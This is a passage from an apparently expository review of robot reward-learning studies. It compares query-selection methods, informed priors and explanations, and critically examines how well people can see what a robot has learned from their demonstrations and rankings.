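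In the dish example, the best motion is A for one kind of person and C for the other. Stacking distance then has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0, so the robot is sure about it. The robot is unsure about height, which has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3.

The person cannot see $z^*$ and has to guess it from the queries. The model assumes that people expect a robot to show motions resembling what it has learned:

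$$P(Q \mid z) \propto \exp\left(-\lVert (\mu_Q, \sigma_Q) - z \rVert^2\right)$$

Here $\mu_Q$ and $\sigma_Q$ are the averages and standard deviations of the features over the motions in query $Q$. The person concludes that the robot knows about stacking if both motions stack the dish, and that the robot is still unsure if only one does. In the model, people remember only the last few queries.

Suppose the person thinks the robot is equally likely to know or not know about the stack (an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for stacking distance). If we ignore the normalising constant, one query showing A and B lowers the person's probability that the robot knows from 50% to 38%, and three such queries lower it to 18%. One query showing A and C raises it from 50% to 62%, and three raise it to 82%.

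The new rule adds this probability to the information gain:

$$\text{score}(Q) = \text{information gain}(Q) + \lambda \, P_{\text{person}}(z^* \mid Q, \text{recent queries})$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the robot gives to being understood. At $\lambda = 0$, the rule is ordinary information gain. At $\lambda = 1$, the value Habibian and colleagues recommend starting with, the pair A and B scores 0.41 and the pair A and C scores 0.65. The robot now shows the clear pair and gains a third less information.

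Each consistent answer leaves the robot less to learn, so the first term shrinks towards zero and the second dominates. Once the robot is certain, it shows motions that match the one it plans to carry out. Habibian and colleagues prove this for people whose preferences stay fixed and who answer consistently. This behaviour may be most useful when those conditions fail, because a robot that is certain of the wrong weights will show the wrong motion, and the person can object.

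An online survey tested whether people interpret the robot's queries as the model predicts. Fifty participants watched sets of three queries chosen only to reveal what the robot had learned. They then rated from 1 to 5 how well it understood each of three preferences: the height of its hand, its distance from a ball, and whether it should finish above a bowl. When the robot was unsure only about height, the average ratings were 2.71 for height, 4.67 for the ball and 4.15 for the bowl. When it was also unsure about the ball, they were 2.22 for height, 2.17 for the ball and about 3.6 for the bowl.

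People can evidently tell from a robot's queries which preferences it has learned, though not perfectly. The bowl's rating dropped even though the robot was equally sure about the bowl in both cases, possibly because its visible doubt about the other two preferences made it look less sure of this one. The survey included no queries chosen by information gain, so it could not show that people misread those.

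### Human error and robot regret

The paper's simulations measure both human error and robot regret, which are easy to confuse. Human error is the difference between what the robot has learned and what the person thinks it has learned. Robot regret, as before, is the reward lost because the robot has not learned what the person wants. A robot can learn the task without its teacher being able to tell (low regret, high human error), or fail to learn it while its teacher knows that it has failed (high regret, low human error).

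Habibian and colleagues simulated 100 people with randomly drawn weights, each of whom answered 20 queries. These are the averages at the end of the robot-arm task:

| How the robot chose queries | Human error | Robot regret | "I don't know" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.69 | 0.02 | 9% |
| Information gain | 0.73 | below 0.01 | 30% |
| Revealing only | 0.37 | 0.02 | 18% |
| Combined rule | 0.39 | below 0.01 | 33% |

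When queries were chosen for information gain, the simulated people learned no more about the robot than they did from random queries. Purely revealing queries were no better than random ones at teaching the robot. The combined rule came close to the best result on both measures, with no statistically significant difference from it on either.

Raising the weight $\lambda$ from 1 to 100 increased regret from 0.001 to 0.020, about the level of random queries, but lowered human error only from 0.39 to 0.35. A simulated person who remembered only the latest query stayed just as mistaken throughout, while one who remembered three did about as well as the method allowed.

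The results for human error are partly circular, because the simulated people interpreted queries with the same formula that the robot used to choose them. The regret results avoid this problem because the simulated people's beliefs about the robot did not affect their answers. They are therefore the paper's best evidence that making queries clearer need not slow learning. All the regrets were small, though, and even with random queries the robot had learned most of what it needed after 20 answers about three features.

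### Equal ratings of what the robots learned

The first in-person study compared information gain with the combined rule. Ten people taught a seven-jointed arm to stack dishes, mark a target and sort objects onto shelves according to their own preferences. They did each task with both rules, without being told which was in use, and answered eight queries each time. They rated the queries, then watched the robot play back the best motion it had learned and rated how well it matched what they wanted.

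| Average rating (1 to 7) | Information gain | Combined rule | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned behaviour matched preferences | 5.47 | 5.92 | .233 |
| Queries were easy to answer | 4.12 | 5.40 | < .01 |
| Queries revealed what the robot had learned | 3.12 | 5.22 | < .01 |
| Robot focused on specific parts of the task | 3.72 | 4.97 | < .01 |

Habibian and colleagues conclude that the combined rule learned as efficiently as information gain. In this study, that conclusion rests on the first row of the table, where the difference was not significant, but a nonsignificant difference does not show that the two were equal. The reported test implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.3 to 1.2 points for the difference. The interval includes zero, but its upper end is nearly as large as the difference in ease, which the paper treats as a clear effect.

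The interval is only approximate. With ten people trying two methods, the standard test would have 9 residual degrees of freedom, but the published tests have 78. The analysis must have treated many ratings from the same person as separate observations, so the p values in the other rows are probably too small.

No objective score fills the gap. Because participants taught their own goals, the researchers had no reference weights and could not compute regret. They reported a measure called convergence instead:

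$$\text{convergence} = \lVert \phi(\hat{\xi}) - \phi(A) \rVert + \lVert \phi(\hat{\xi}) - \phi(B) \rVert$$

Convergence is the distance, measured in features, from the two motions in a query, A and B, to the final learned motion $\hat{\xi}$. Under the combined rule, this distance fell over the eight queries, so the robot increasingly showed motions like the one it would settle on. Under information gain, the queries often stayed far from the learned motion. Convergence does not measure learning, because a robot that had learned entirely the wrong weights and then showed two copies of the wrong motion would get a perfect score of zero.

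An objective comparison was possible even without reference weights. Ten held-back queries at the end of each task, like those in Wilde and colleagues' study, would have shown whether one robot had learned its teacher's preferences better than the other.

The ratings of ease are surprising because the simulated people answered "I don't know" about equally often under the two rules. Simulated people hesitate only when two motions have nearly the same reward. Real people may also hesitate when the motions differ in several ways at once. Some participants said they weren't sure which part of a query to attend to, for example when one motion got the height right and the other got the stacking right.

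The researchers also asked participants whether the robot had improved, but did not analyse the answers because the scale's two items were too inconsistent (Cronbach's alpha of .25). One item stated that the robot learned and improved, and the other that it kept asking things the participant thought it already knew. The researchers suspect that people interpreted the items differently. Participants could also agree with both, since a robot that displays what it has learned will repeat itself by design.

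### Twelve queries and no deployment

In the second study, ten new participants had to make a decision based on their impression of the robot. In the first of two tasks, the robot sorted a cup onto a shelf and had to learn which cup to take, which shelf to put it on, and whether to place it at the front or the back. The researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to take, whatever people answered. After twelve queries, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well it had learned each preference.

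With the information-gain robot, participants gave middling ratings to everything. They were right to doubt that it had learned which cup to take, but they had similar doubts about the shelf (4.50) and the position on it (4.15), which it had learned. When the same participants taught the robot with the combined rule, they rated the shelf and position at 6.05 and 6.60 and recognised that it had not learned which cup to take. A person who knows this can concentrate on teaching the cup.

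This is the paper's cleanest result because it doesn't depend on knowing anyone's true weights. The researchers had arranged the robot's failure themselves, so they knew what it had not learned.

The other task was stacking dishes, with no limits on learning, and participants could deploy the robot at any of up to twelve queries. Regret typically fell below the threshold of 0.2 after two to four queries. Participants deployed the combined-rule robot after about six, a few more than needed to get below the threshold. With the information-gain robot they answered all twelve, eight to ten more than needed.

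How much the robot had learned by then depends on the reference reward. Habibian and colleagues write that they had no access to participants' true weights in the first study, and they do not explain how they obtained them in the second. They might have asked participants beforehand how they wanted the dishes carried and translated the replies into weights, or they might have used the weights that the robot estimated from all of a participant's answers. If they used the robot's estimates, low regret after three queries would mean only that later answers did not change the robot's estimate much, which is weaker evidence that the estimate was right.

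One participant changed preferences several times while teaching, and the researchers acknowledge that this made it unclear when that person's robot was ready. A fixed reference reward is the wrong measure for someone whose preferences change, and it is reasonable for such a person to keep teaching after changing their mind.

The threshold may also be easy to meet, depending on how the researchers scaled the features. In the invented dish example, the robot's belief is split evenly between carrying low and carrying high. If it picks the wrong height, the person loses 0.36, so its average regret is 0.18. That robot would meet a threshold of 0.2 without knowing whether to carry the dishes high or low, and a participant who kept teaching it would be right to do so. The real task's features may have a different scale, but the example is a reason not to count every later answer as wasted. Habibian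 and colleagues treat the first crossing as a lower bound on when the robot was ready.

### Hidden learning and apparent learning

If the regret figures are roughly right, the information-gain robot did learn, although the deployment decisions alone would suggest that it hadn't. Participants withheld deployment because the queries gave them no sign that the robot was ready. This was sensible, since a person who has watched a robot miss the stack in half of its latest motions has no good reason to let it handle plates unsupervised.

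The first study suggests that participants in the second would have deployed the robot sooner if they had seen what it planned to do. In the first study, people saw the learned motion after eight queries and gave the information-gain robot an average of 5.47 out of 7 for matching their preferences. The comparison is loose because the second study used different people and a slightly modified task.

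Neither study included a baseline in which an information-gain robot plays its current best motion after every answer, or whenever the person asks to see it. This would add one motion to each query, which takes significant time on a slow arm, but it would need no model of how people interpret queries and would give up no information. Until somebody runs this comparison, the experiment shows that people need to see what a robot has learned before they will delegate to it, but not that revealing queries are the best way to show them. Mirenzi and Admoni, who call this study the closest work to their own, have the person build the teaching pairs while the robot shows separate pairs to report what it has learned.

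Users' decisions to deploy the combined-rule robot do not prove that it had learned, either. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 papers on people teaching robots and found several in which teachers made the reverse mistake, believing that a robot was learning from them when it was not. Scripted movements and well-timed gaze made these robots look as if they were learning, and the teachers exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing to help. Dallas and colleagues conclude that teachers judge learning mainly from visible behaviour. A robot that always showed two nearly identical motions would also look confident, whether or not it had learned anything.

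The combined rule partly protects against this because its queries come from the robot's actual belief. In the cup task, participants noticed what was missing but were not offered the chance to deploy the robot. Combining the two halves of the second study would make a stronger test. If participants refused to deploy a robot that could not learn about the cup but deployed one that could, their decisions would reflect the robot's learning and not just how tidy its queries were.

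*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) likewise finds, across the wider literature, that when robots reveal what they have learned, people's expectations move closer to what the robots can do. This does not always increase trust, whichever definition of trust is used. It shouldn't always do so, because someone who learns that the robot has not understood which cup to take should trust it less.

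Another option is to let the robot decide when it has learned enough. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a robot learns from demonstrations and stops asking for more when

$$P(\text{regret} \le \varepsilon \mid D) \ge \alpha$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable regret and $\alpha$ is the required confidence. The robot doesn't know the person's true weights, so it calculates this probability from its own belief. This stopping rule could have spared the participants in the stacking task many of their twelve queries. But it relies on the belief being sound. If the person cares about something that is missing from the feature list, the robot can become confident that its regret is low while still doing the task badly, and someone has to see the motion to notice.

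## Better reward recovery that users did not prefer

Habibian and colleagues changed a robot's queries so that people could see what it had learned. Most research on reward learning tries to improve the learning itself, so that the robot gets closer to the reference reward from the same amount of teaching. Merker and colleagues took this approach in two 2026 studies, and participants in neither study significantly preferred the methods that recovered the reward best. Participants guided a real arm by hand in the demonstration study (*Robots That Know What to Ask*, May) and chose between simulated motions on a screen in the query study (*Asking Smarter Questions*, October). Each study assigned its 12 participants the coffee-carrying goal with its four objectives.

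### Indifference and inattention

Both studies address the same weakness of learning from demonstrations. Suppose someone shows a robot ten times how to carry a mug past a laptop. The mug stays upright every time, but its distance from the laptop varies from 10 to 50 centimetres. The person may not care how close it gets, or they may care a lot but have been busy trying not to spill. Merker and colleagues call a feature like laptop distance underspecified, meaning that the demonstrations give too little information about how the robot should treat it.

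The choice model shows why the robot cannot resolve this from the demonstrations alone. If each feature $i$ has its own attention level $\beta_i$, the probability of a demonstration is

$$P(\xi \mid w, \beta) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i w_i \phi_i(\xi)\right)$$

The weight and the attention level affect the demonstrations only through their product. A person who gives laptop distance a weight of 0.8 but does not attend to it produces the same demonstrations as a person who attends to it fully and gives it a weight of 0. Software that assumes equal attention to every feature always infers a weight of 0 in both cases, so the robot carries coffee right past the laptop.

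The method in the demonstration study looks for features that vary more than they would if the person were attending to them. Some features normally vary more than others, so the researchers simulated demonstrators who attended to each feature and demonstrators who ignored it, and recorded the variance in both cases. Suppose the typical variance of laptop distance is 1 when people attend to it and 5 when they don't, and ten real demonstrations have a variance of 3. Under the chi-squared distribution that the researchers fitted to such variances, this result is about 35 times as likely if the person ignored the laptop. The robot then names the feature and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. If the person is indifferent to the feature, the distance should keep varying.

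The user studies didn't test that last possibility, because the assigned objectives ruled out indifference. Merker and colleagues also supplied the correct weak feature instead of relying on the detection method. The studies compare how well people teach, and how they feel about teaching, when the robot asks for help in different ways.

### Three ways to ask for a demonstration

In the demonstration study, each participant taught the robot under three conditions, in an order that varied between people. In the unguided condition, the robot asked for a demonstration. In the rollout condition, it first carried out a motion based on the reward function it had learned so far, then asked for a demonstration. In the explanation condition, it stated which feature it was unsure about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asked for a demonstration focused on that feature. In every condition, participants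 were told to aim their demonstrations specifically at what the robot did not understand.

After a practice round, participants gave three demonstrations to a robot that was weak on distance to people and three to another that was weak on distance to the laptop. For each robot, the software learned a reward function from the three new demonstrations and a fixed set of earlier ones, and the researchers computed how much the normalized reward had changed.

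| | Unguided | Rollout | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in normalized reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Seconds per demonstration | 17.3 | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| Participants who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Only the change in reward differed significantly between conditions, F(2, 22) = 14.94, p < .001; workload (p = .480) and preferences (p = .616) did not. The explanation did better than both alternatives, which scored about the same (p = .966). Five of the 12 people preferred the rollout method, even though reward recovery fell on average under it. The paper does not break recovery down by preference, so those five may have taught better than average with rollouts.

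Twelve people are too few to show that the methods were equally popular, but enough to make a very strong preference for explanations unlikely. If four out of five people in general preferred explanations, the chance of finding five or fewer who did in a sample of 12 would be below 1%.

Extra teaching made the robot slightly worse in two conditions, possibly because participants were told to concentrate on whatever the robot did not understand. A participant who follows that instruction will take less care over everything else, and software that assumes people attend equally to everything will treat this as indifference.

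### How much the weighting contributed

The explanation condition also differed from the others in a way participants could not see. The robot's software assumed that people had focused on the feature they were told to focus on. It gave that feature a high $\beta$ in the new demonstrations and a low $\beta$ in the old ones, and did the reverse for the other features. In the unguided and rollout conditions, it used the same $\beta$ for all features and demonstrations.

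This weighting can matter a lot. Suppose the mug's angle and the laptop distance are equally important, and the robot has ten old demonstrations in which the person attended only to the mug and three new ones in which they attended only to the laptop. Suppose also that each demonstration provides evidence of strength 10 for the feature the person attended to and 0 for the other. Pooling all 13 gives an average of 7.7 for the mug and 2.3 for the laptop, so the robot estimates that the mug matters more than three times as much. With the weighting, it learns about the mug from the old demonstrations and about the laptop from the new ones, and finds them equally important.

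When Merker and colleagues removed the weighting from the explanation condition, its change in normalized reward dropped from +0.021 to −0.017, almost the same as in the other two conditions. When they instead applied the weighting to all three conditions, the explanation condition still scored highest, but the differences were no longer significant (all p ≥ .183). Most of the measured benefit therefore came from how the software interpreted the demonstrations, and the study does not establish that the explanation led people to give better ones.

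Merker and colleagues defend the original comparison by arguing that only the explanation justifies the weighting. Without one, people might focus on any of the four features, and the software would assume they had attended to something they had not. This argument is good for the new demonstrations but weaker for the old ones, because the robot's uncertainty about the laptop comes from the old demonstrations and does not depend on how it asks for the next ones. A robot could therefore discount the old evidence about the laptop in every condition. Merker and colleagues did not test the two parts of the weighting separately, so it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain if it did.

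After the explanation, people overwhelmingly reported emphasising the feature that the robot had named, and they became less consistent on the other features. In the task about distance to people, the spread between participants in laptop distance was more than three times as large as in the unguided condition. But their average performance on the named feature barely changed. The average scores for distance to people, where higher values mean more distance, were 0.412 unguided, 0.393 after a rollout and 0.418 after an explanation.

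Those averages combine participants who interpreted the robot's explanation differently. Some took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, and moved closer to the laptop than they had in the other conditions. Others took it as a request to stay as far away as possible. From the explanation, participants could tell which feature was the problem but not what the robot was doing wrong.

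### What people liked about watching the robot

A rollout, by contrast, shows the robot's mistake but leaves the person to work out which feature caused it. Participants often got this wrong and emphasised a feature that the robot already handled well. This error is easy to make because any one motion has a height, a tilt, and a distance from everything on the table. If the arm passes a little close to both the laptop and the person, the viewer cannot tell which distance the robot has misjudged and which is the best the space allows.

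The people who preferred rollouts gave sensible reasons. One found it easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory" than to invent a whole demonstration. Another found flaws easier to identify and correct after seeing the path the robot considered best. People who preferred the explanation liked knowing where to focus their effort, and one was glad not to do several things at once. One of the two people who preferred no guidance said demonstrations were easiest that way, because knowing what confused the robot meant having to think about how to convey the correction.

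All of these reasons concern the experience of teaching. None of the reported comments is about whether the robot ended up doing the task better, and participants had little basis for judging that. They did not see the effect of their demonstrations, and most of the measured gain came from a weighting that affected only calculations they knew nothing about.

The comments also suggest a condition the study did not include, in which the robot carries out its planned motion and then names the feature it is unsure about. Merker and colleagues propose something similar for future work, pairing the feature's name with a visualisation of the intended behaviour. This combination might appeal to both groups of five and should reduce misidentified features and misread requests.

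### A prior that participants could not see

The query study more clearly separates the parts of the method that users can see from those they can't. It also starts by diagnosing which features the earlier teaching covered badly, but the robot then asks people to choose between pairs of motions instead of giving more demonstrations. Merker and colleagues used the diagnosis in two ways.

One was an informed prior, a corrected version of the robot's belief before it starts asking questions. Without the correction, a robot that has watched someone neglect the laptop might start with an estimate of 0.05, give or take 0.1, for the laptop's weight. If the true weight is 0.5, the robot is confident in a wrong estimate and must use its first queries to correct it. The informed prior keeps what the demonstrations showed about well-taught features, discards what they showed about underspecified ones,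 and holds the weights of irrelevant features, such as distance to an apple, near zero. Because the robot is now most uncertain about the laptop, the information-gain rule picks pairs of motions that differ in their distance from the laptop.

The other was an explanation, which included the name of the weak feature and a request for the person to focus on it when comparing the motions. The software then treated the person's choices as depending on that feature alone.

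Each participant tried all four combinations of prior and explanation. They answered ten queries per task on two tasks with each combination, for a total of 80 queries. A simulated demonstrator who ignored the weak feature supplied the same initial teaching for everyone. Participants gave no demonstrations, so differences in the results cannot come from how well they demonstrated.

Merker and colleagues showed the motions side by side in a simulator because they considered it unsafe to run arbitrary motions on a real arm, and a safety filter would have removed the bad motions that the robot needs to ask about. But choices made on a screen may differ from those made beside a robot. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025), people saw the same 25 pairs of motions in three interfaces, and their choices agreed only about 70% of the time between any two. Some of that disagreement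 is probably ordinary inconsistency, which would also occur if people saw the same pair twice in one interface.

| | Neither | Informed prior only | Explanation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward recovery | lowest | middle | middle | highest |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 24.7 | 25.1 | 17.6 | 17.2 |
| Mean rank (1 is best) | 2.75 | 3.00 | 2.17 | 2.08 |

The informed prior and the explanation each improved reward recovery on their own, by similar amounts (p = .976 for the difference between them), and using both improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Across the whole design, partial eta squared was .920 for the prior and .867 for the explanation, both very large for a study of human behaviour.

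Participants' reports reflected the explanation but not the informed prior. Average workload was 21.15 both with and without the prior (p = .985). The prior also had no significant effect on how easy the queries were, how well people understood their purpose, or whether people thought the queries covered what mattered. The informed prior without an explanation had the worst mean rank of the four conditions, 3.00. The condition with neither improvement had a similar mean rank, 2.75, so people apparently didn't notice the prior rather than disliked it.

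Users could perhaps have noticed the informed prior's effect, since it changes which pairs of motions appear, and someone paying close attention might see that the robot keeps asking about the laptop. But without an explanation, a run of similar questions could look like focus or like repetition, and people cannot see the errors that the prior has already corrected. The robot also chose its queries by information gain alone, as did the robot that participants in Habibian and colleagues' study would not deploy.

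### Explanations and the wish to balance

Participants found queries easier to answer with an explanation (p = .002) and understood the queries' purpose better (p = .026), and workload fell by about 7 points out of 100. In the demonstration study, an explanation made no significant difference to workload, perhaps because moving the arm by hand takes physical effort that an explanation does little to reduce. Participants who had to move the arm rated physical demand at 31.7 on average after an explanation, compared with 3.8 for those who answered queries with one.

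The overall rankings in the query study did not differ significantly (p = .231), and Merker and colleagues report no support for their hypothesis that people prefer having an explanation. Their test may not be sensitive enough for that hypothesis, because it looks for any difference among the four conditions, while the hypothesis concerns a single comparison. Averaging the published ranks gives 2.13 for the two conditions with an explanation and 2.88 for the two without. A test of that comparison alone gives a p value of about .05, which is borderline evidence that people did prefer explanations. The informed prior made little difference to the average rank, which was 2.54 with it and 2.46 without it.

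The explanation did not significantly improve ratings on the "expression" scale (p = .113). On its two items, participants rated whether the queries covered important parts of the task and whether the robot wasted queries on things that didn't matter. Participants had just heard that four objectives mattered, but the robot then asked them to consider one, so they could reasonably have thought that such queries covered less of the task. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features personally.

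The simulations in the same paper suggest that the users had good reason for their preference. With one underspecified feature, robots that combined the informed prior with explanations learned quickly at first and then got worse as the answers accumulated. The software limits the overall length of the weight vector, so when one weight grows the others have to shrink. Suppose all four true weights are 0.5 and the robot starts with a weight of 0 for the laptop and 0.58 for each of the others, which gives an alignment score of 0.87. A few answers about the laptop raise its weight to 0.5 and the score to 1. But the person keeps choosing the motion farther from the laptop, as the robot asked, so the weight keeps rising. When it reaches 0.8, the other three have shrunk to 0.35 each and the score has fallen to 0.92. The robot cannot learn when to stop raising the weight from answers about one feature,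 because they contain no information about how that feature trades off against the rest.

The participants who wanted to balance the features had therefore identified a real limitation that was not visible in the reward scores after ten queries. Merker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and suggest expanding the explanation to more features as the robot resolves its initial uncertainty.

In simulation, a robot with the ordinary prior eventually did worse with explanations than without them, but with real participants it did better with them after ten queries (p = .001). A simulated person without an explanation weighs all the features perfectly in every comparison, so an explanation can only take information away. Real people watching two arms move at once probably miss some of the differences, so it helps them to know where to look.

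### Whether the gains were visible

Neither study showed participants the behaviour that resulted from their teaching, so we can't conclude from these results that people don't care whether a robot learns their goal. In the demonstration study, the rollout came before the new demonstrations, so it showed the robot's old mistakes and not the effect of correcting them. Merker and colleagues mention the lack of explicit performance feedback as a possible reason for the low workload. In the query study, participants watched three example motions before each condition, but the researchers had chosen these using the reference reward, so they showed what a well-taught robot would do and not what this one had learned. The participants then chose between pairs of motions, and at the end they ranked the conditions.

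The gains in the demonstration study might have been hard to notice in any case. The explanation condition's final score was 0.039 higher than the unguided condition's on a scale from the worst available motions to the best. If each of the four features runs from 0 to 1 and counts equally, the best and worst motions can differ by at most 4 points, so the gain is at most 0.16 points. If the distance to the laptop can vary by 60 centimetres, the arm would pass up to 9 centimetres farther away if the whole gain went into that distance, or about 2 centimetres if the gain were spread evenly over all four features. Someone comparing two motions side by side might notice a difference of 9 centimetres, but hardly anyone would notice 2, especially from memory after switching conditions.

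Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, offer a way to model this. They let people answer "about equal" and add a minimum perceivable difference, $\delta$, to the choice model:

$$P(\text{choose } A) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(\delta + R(B) - R(A)\right)}$$

The probability of choosing B has the same form with A and B swapped, and the remaining probability goes to "about equal". With $\delta = 1$, the value in their simulations, a person comparing two motions whose rewards differ by 0.16 calls them about equal 46% of the time, picks the better one 30% of the time and picks the worse one 24% of the time. If the rewards differ by 2, the person picks the better one 73% of the time and the worse one only 5% of the time. The scale of the rewards varies between studies, so these figures don't predict what Merker and colleagues' participants would have chosen, but they show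 how a real improvement can be too small for a person to judge reliably.

The gains in the query study were probably larger. In simulation, the informed prior beat the standard method by an average of 11.3% after ten queries. The paper shows the corresponding results for real participants in a chart. The very high partial eta squared (.920 for 12 people) does not show how large those gains were, because it depends on how consistent an improvement is as well as on its size. It means that the average improvement was about 3.2 times the standard deviation of the individual improvements. An average gain of 0.03 would give the same value as one of 0.3 if it varied a tenth as much from person to person.

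Merker and colleagues also ran some learned motions on a real arm carrying a knife through a kitchen, this time with simulated answers. When the weak feature was the distance to a cat, the standard method took the knife substantially closer to the cat than the informed prior did, a difference people would presumably notice. When the weak feature was the direction of the blade, all the methods produced similar motions. When it was the distance to the stove, the scores differed a lot but some of the motions did not look very different. The software measured distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the arm could pass close to the edge of the stove and still be scored as keeping away. Whether people can see an improvement therefore depends on the feature, how the software measures it, and the size of the gain.

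No participants judged those motions, but Bıyık and colleagues had collected such judgments seven years earlier. Their study compared information gain with an older rule, volume removal, which often produced pairs of motions that people could hardly tell apart. Fifteen participants answered 15 queries from each method in two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into a basket. They then watched one motion based on each learned reward function and rated how strongly they agreed that the information-gain motion suited their preferences better. They significantly favoured it in both tasks (p < .05). The wording may have raised the ratings slightly, since people tend to agree with statements put to them.

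The queries from the two methods came in random order, so participants did not know which method had produced which question. This kept their opinion of the result separate from their experience of the teaching. Merker and colleagues' participants experienced only the teaching, so they could not separate the two. A similar comparison would have been easy to add to the query study. The software updated its belief after every answer, so it could have played the best motion from each condition before participants ranked them.

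## Query methods that learn about equally well but are rated differently

Participants in Merker and colleagues' query study apparently did not notice that a better prior had improved the robot's learning. In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024) studied nearly the opposite situation, comparing three query-selection methods that learn about equally well in some simulations but show people very different behaviours. Participants taught a JACO assistive robot arm how to hand them a marker, a cup and a spoon, and taught Blossom, a small tabletop robot, to express happiness, sadness and anger through gestures. The method that shows the worst behaviours in simulation came last in the participants' overall ranking.

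### Three ways to choose what people rank

Participants saw three behaviours at a time and put them in order. The software treats a ranking as a series of choices: the person picks the best of the three, then the better of the remaining two. Under the noisy-rational model with $\beta = 1$, the probability that a person ranks A above B and B above C is

$$P(A \succ B \succ C \mid w) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)} + e^{R(C)}} \times \frac{e^{R(B)}}{e^{R(B)} + e^{R(C)}}$$

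All three methods use these rankings in the same way to update the robot's belief about the weights. They differ only in which behaviours they show.

Information gain favours behaviours that score equally under the robot's current estimate, because the robot can't predict how a person will rank them. It also favours behaviours that differ widely, because people rank those more reliably. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of the 2024 paper, shows that this combination has an awkward consequence as the robot learns.

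Suppose handovers have two features, speed and height, with 0 in the middle of each range, and the available handovers fill a circle of radius 1. A person with weights (0.8, 0.6) likes handovers fast and fairly high. The ideal handover, at (0.8, 0.6), has a reward of 1, and the worst has a reward of −1. Once the robot has nearly learned these weights, the tied handovers that are farthest apart are (0.6, −0.8), which is fast but low, and (−0.6, 0.8), which is high but slow. Both have a reward of 0, the average for a handover picked at random. The robot keeps showing handovers like these, which get one of the two features wrong, even though it has learned almost exactly what the person wants.

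The robot could instead show a better pair, the handovers (0.96, −0.28) and (0, 1), which also tie, but at 0.6, and are 1.6 apart instead of 2. If the robot is unsure only whether the true weights lie 20 degrees to one side of its estimate or the other, the pair that is 2 apart yields 0.080 bits of information and the pair that is 1.6 apart yields 0.052. The robot gets about a third less information from the better pair, but the person sees much better handovers.

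CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) is a general-purpose search method that needs only rankings. It draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution over the features. After each ranking, it moves the centre of the distribution towards the candidates the person ranked highest and widens the distribution in directions that have tended to bring improvement. As the candidates improve, they also become more alike, which makes them harder to rank. If two handovers have rewards of 0.95 and 0.90, a person with $\beta = 1$ prefers the better one only 51% of the time, and a wrong ranking can move the distribution in the wrong direction.

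The combined method, CMA-ES-IG, draws many candidates from the same distribution but shows only a few that differ clearly. Finding the exact most informative set would take too long, so the method sorts the candidates into clusters and shows one from the middle of each. With 32 features, the 2026 version takes about 5 milliseconds to choose a query, while information gain takes more than 6 seconds.

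### What the simulated users saw

In the 2024 paper, Dennler and colleagues simulated 100 users with random weights, each of whom ranked four behaviours 30 times with every method. Besides alignment and regret, they measured the quality of the displayed behaviours, which is the average reference reward of the behaviours in a query:

$$\text{quality}(Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{\xi \in Q} w^* \cdot \phi(\xi)$$

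Alignment and regret measure what the robot has learned, while quality measures what the person sees. The paper reports the area under the curve for each measure, which is effectively its average over the session. A method that learns early therefore scores better than one that catches up at the end.

| | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, 8 features | .848 | .834 | .828 |
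| Alignment, 16 features | .606 | .691 | .717 |
| Alignment, 32 features | .374 | .488 | .517 |
| Regret, 8 features | .331 | .479 | .393 |
| Regret, 16 features | 1.243 | .995 | .759 |
| Regret, 32 features | 2.115 | 1.876 | 1.453 |
| Quality, 8 features | −.001 | .688 | .746 |
| Quality, 16 features | −.003 | .601 | .673 |
| Quality, 32 features | .003 | .450 | .527 |

With 8 features, the alignment scores are nearly the same and information gain has the lowest regret, yet the behaviours it displays are no better than random ones. With 16 and 32 features, CMA-ES-IG comes first on every measure. (Regret seems to be on a different scale from quality. If the weights and features all had a length of at most 1, regret could not exceed 2.)

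The zeros for information gain are mainly a check on the geometry, since the rule's definition makes it pick behaviours from the middle of the reward range. The other two methods lose little learning by avoiding those behaviours, which is the more informative result.

They may lose more than the 2024 figures suggest. In the 2026 version, the alignment scores with 8 features are .849 for information gain, .847 for CMA-ES and .810 for CMA-ES-IG, and the regrets are .332, .413 and .492. The combined method is now last on both, significantly behind information gain (p = .003 for alignment and .010 for regret). Dennler and colleagues also added a simulation with 4 features, in which information gain again learned best:

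| 4 features | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | .928 | .908 | .882 |
| Regret | .116 | .157 | .265 |
| Quality | .00 | .74 | .82 |

This matters for the user study because its handovers had four features and its gestures had six. In simulations with about that many features, the method that people ranked last in the user study learned best.

The gap was smaller in four further simulations that resembled real tasks: landing a spacecraft, driving, designing a robot's face and choosing its voice. Each used four features, most of them derived from data or a neural network. Dennler and colleagues ran a noninferiority test to check whether CMA-ES-IG's alignment was less than 0.03 below information gain's, a margin fixed in advance. CMA-ES-IG passed in all four tasks. For landing, driving and faces, its alignment was between .012 and .015 lower. The voice result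 is doubtful because the main text reports .801 for CMA-ES-IG and .852 for information gain, a gap well over the margin, while the appendix reports .93 and .94. The quality of the displayed behaviours was at most .01 for information gain in every task, and between .47 and .66 for CMA-ES-IG.

### Fourteen people and two robots

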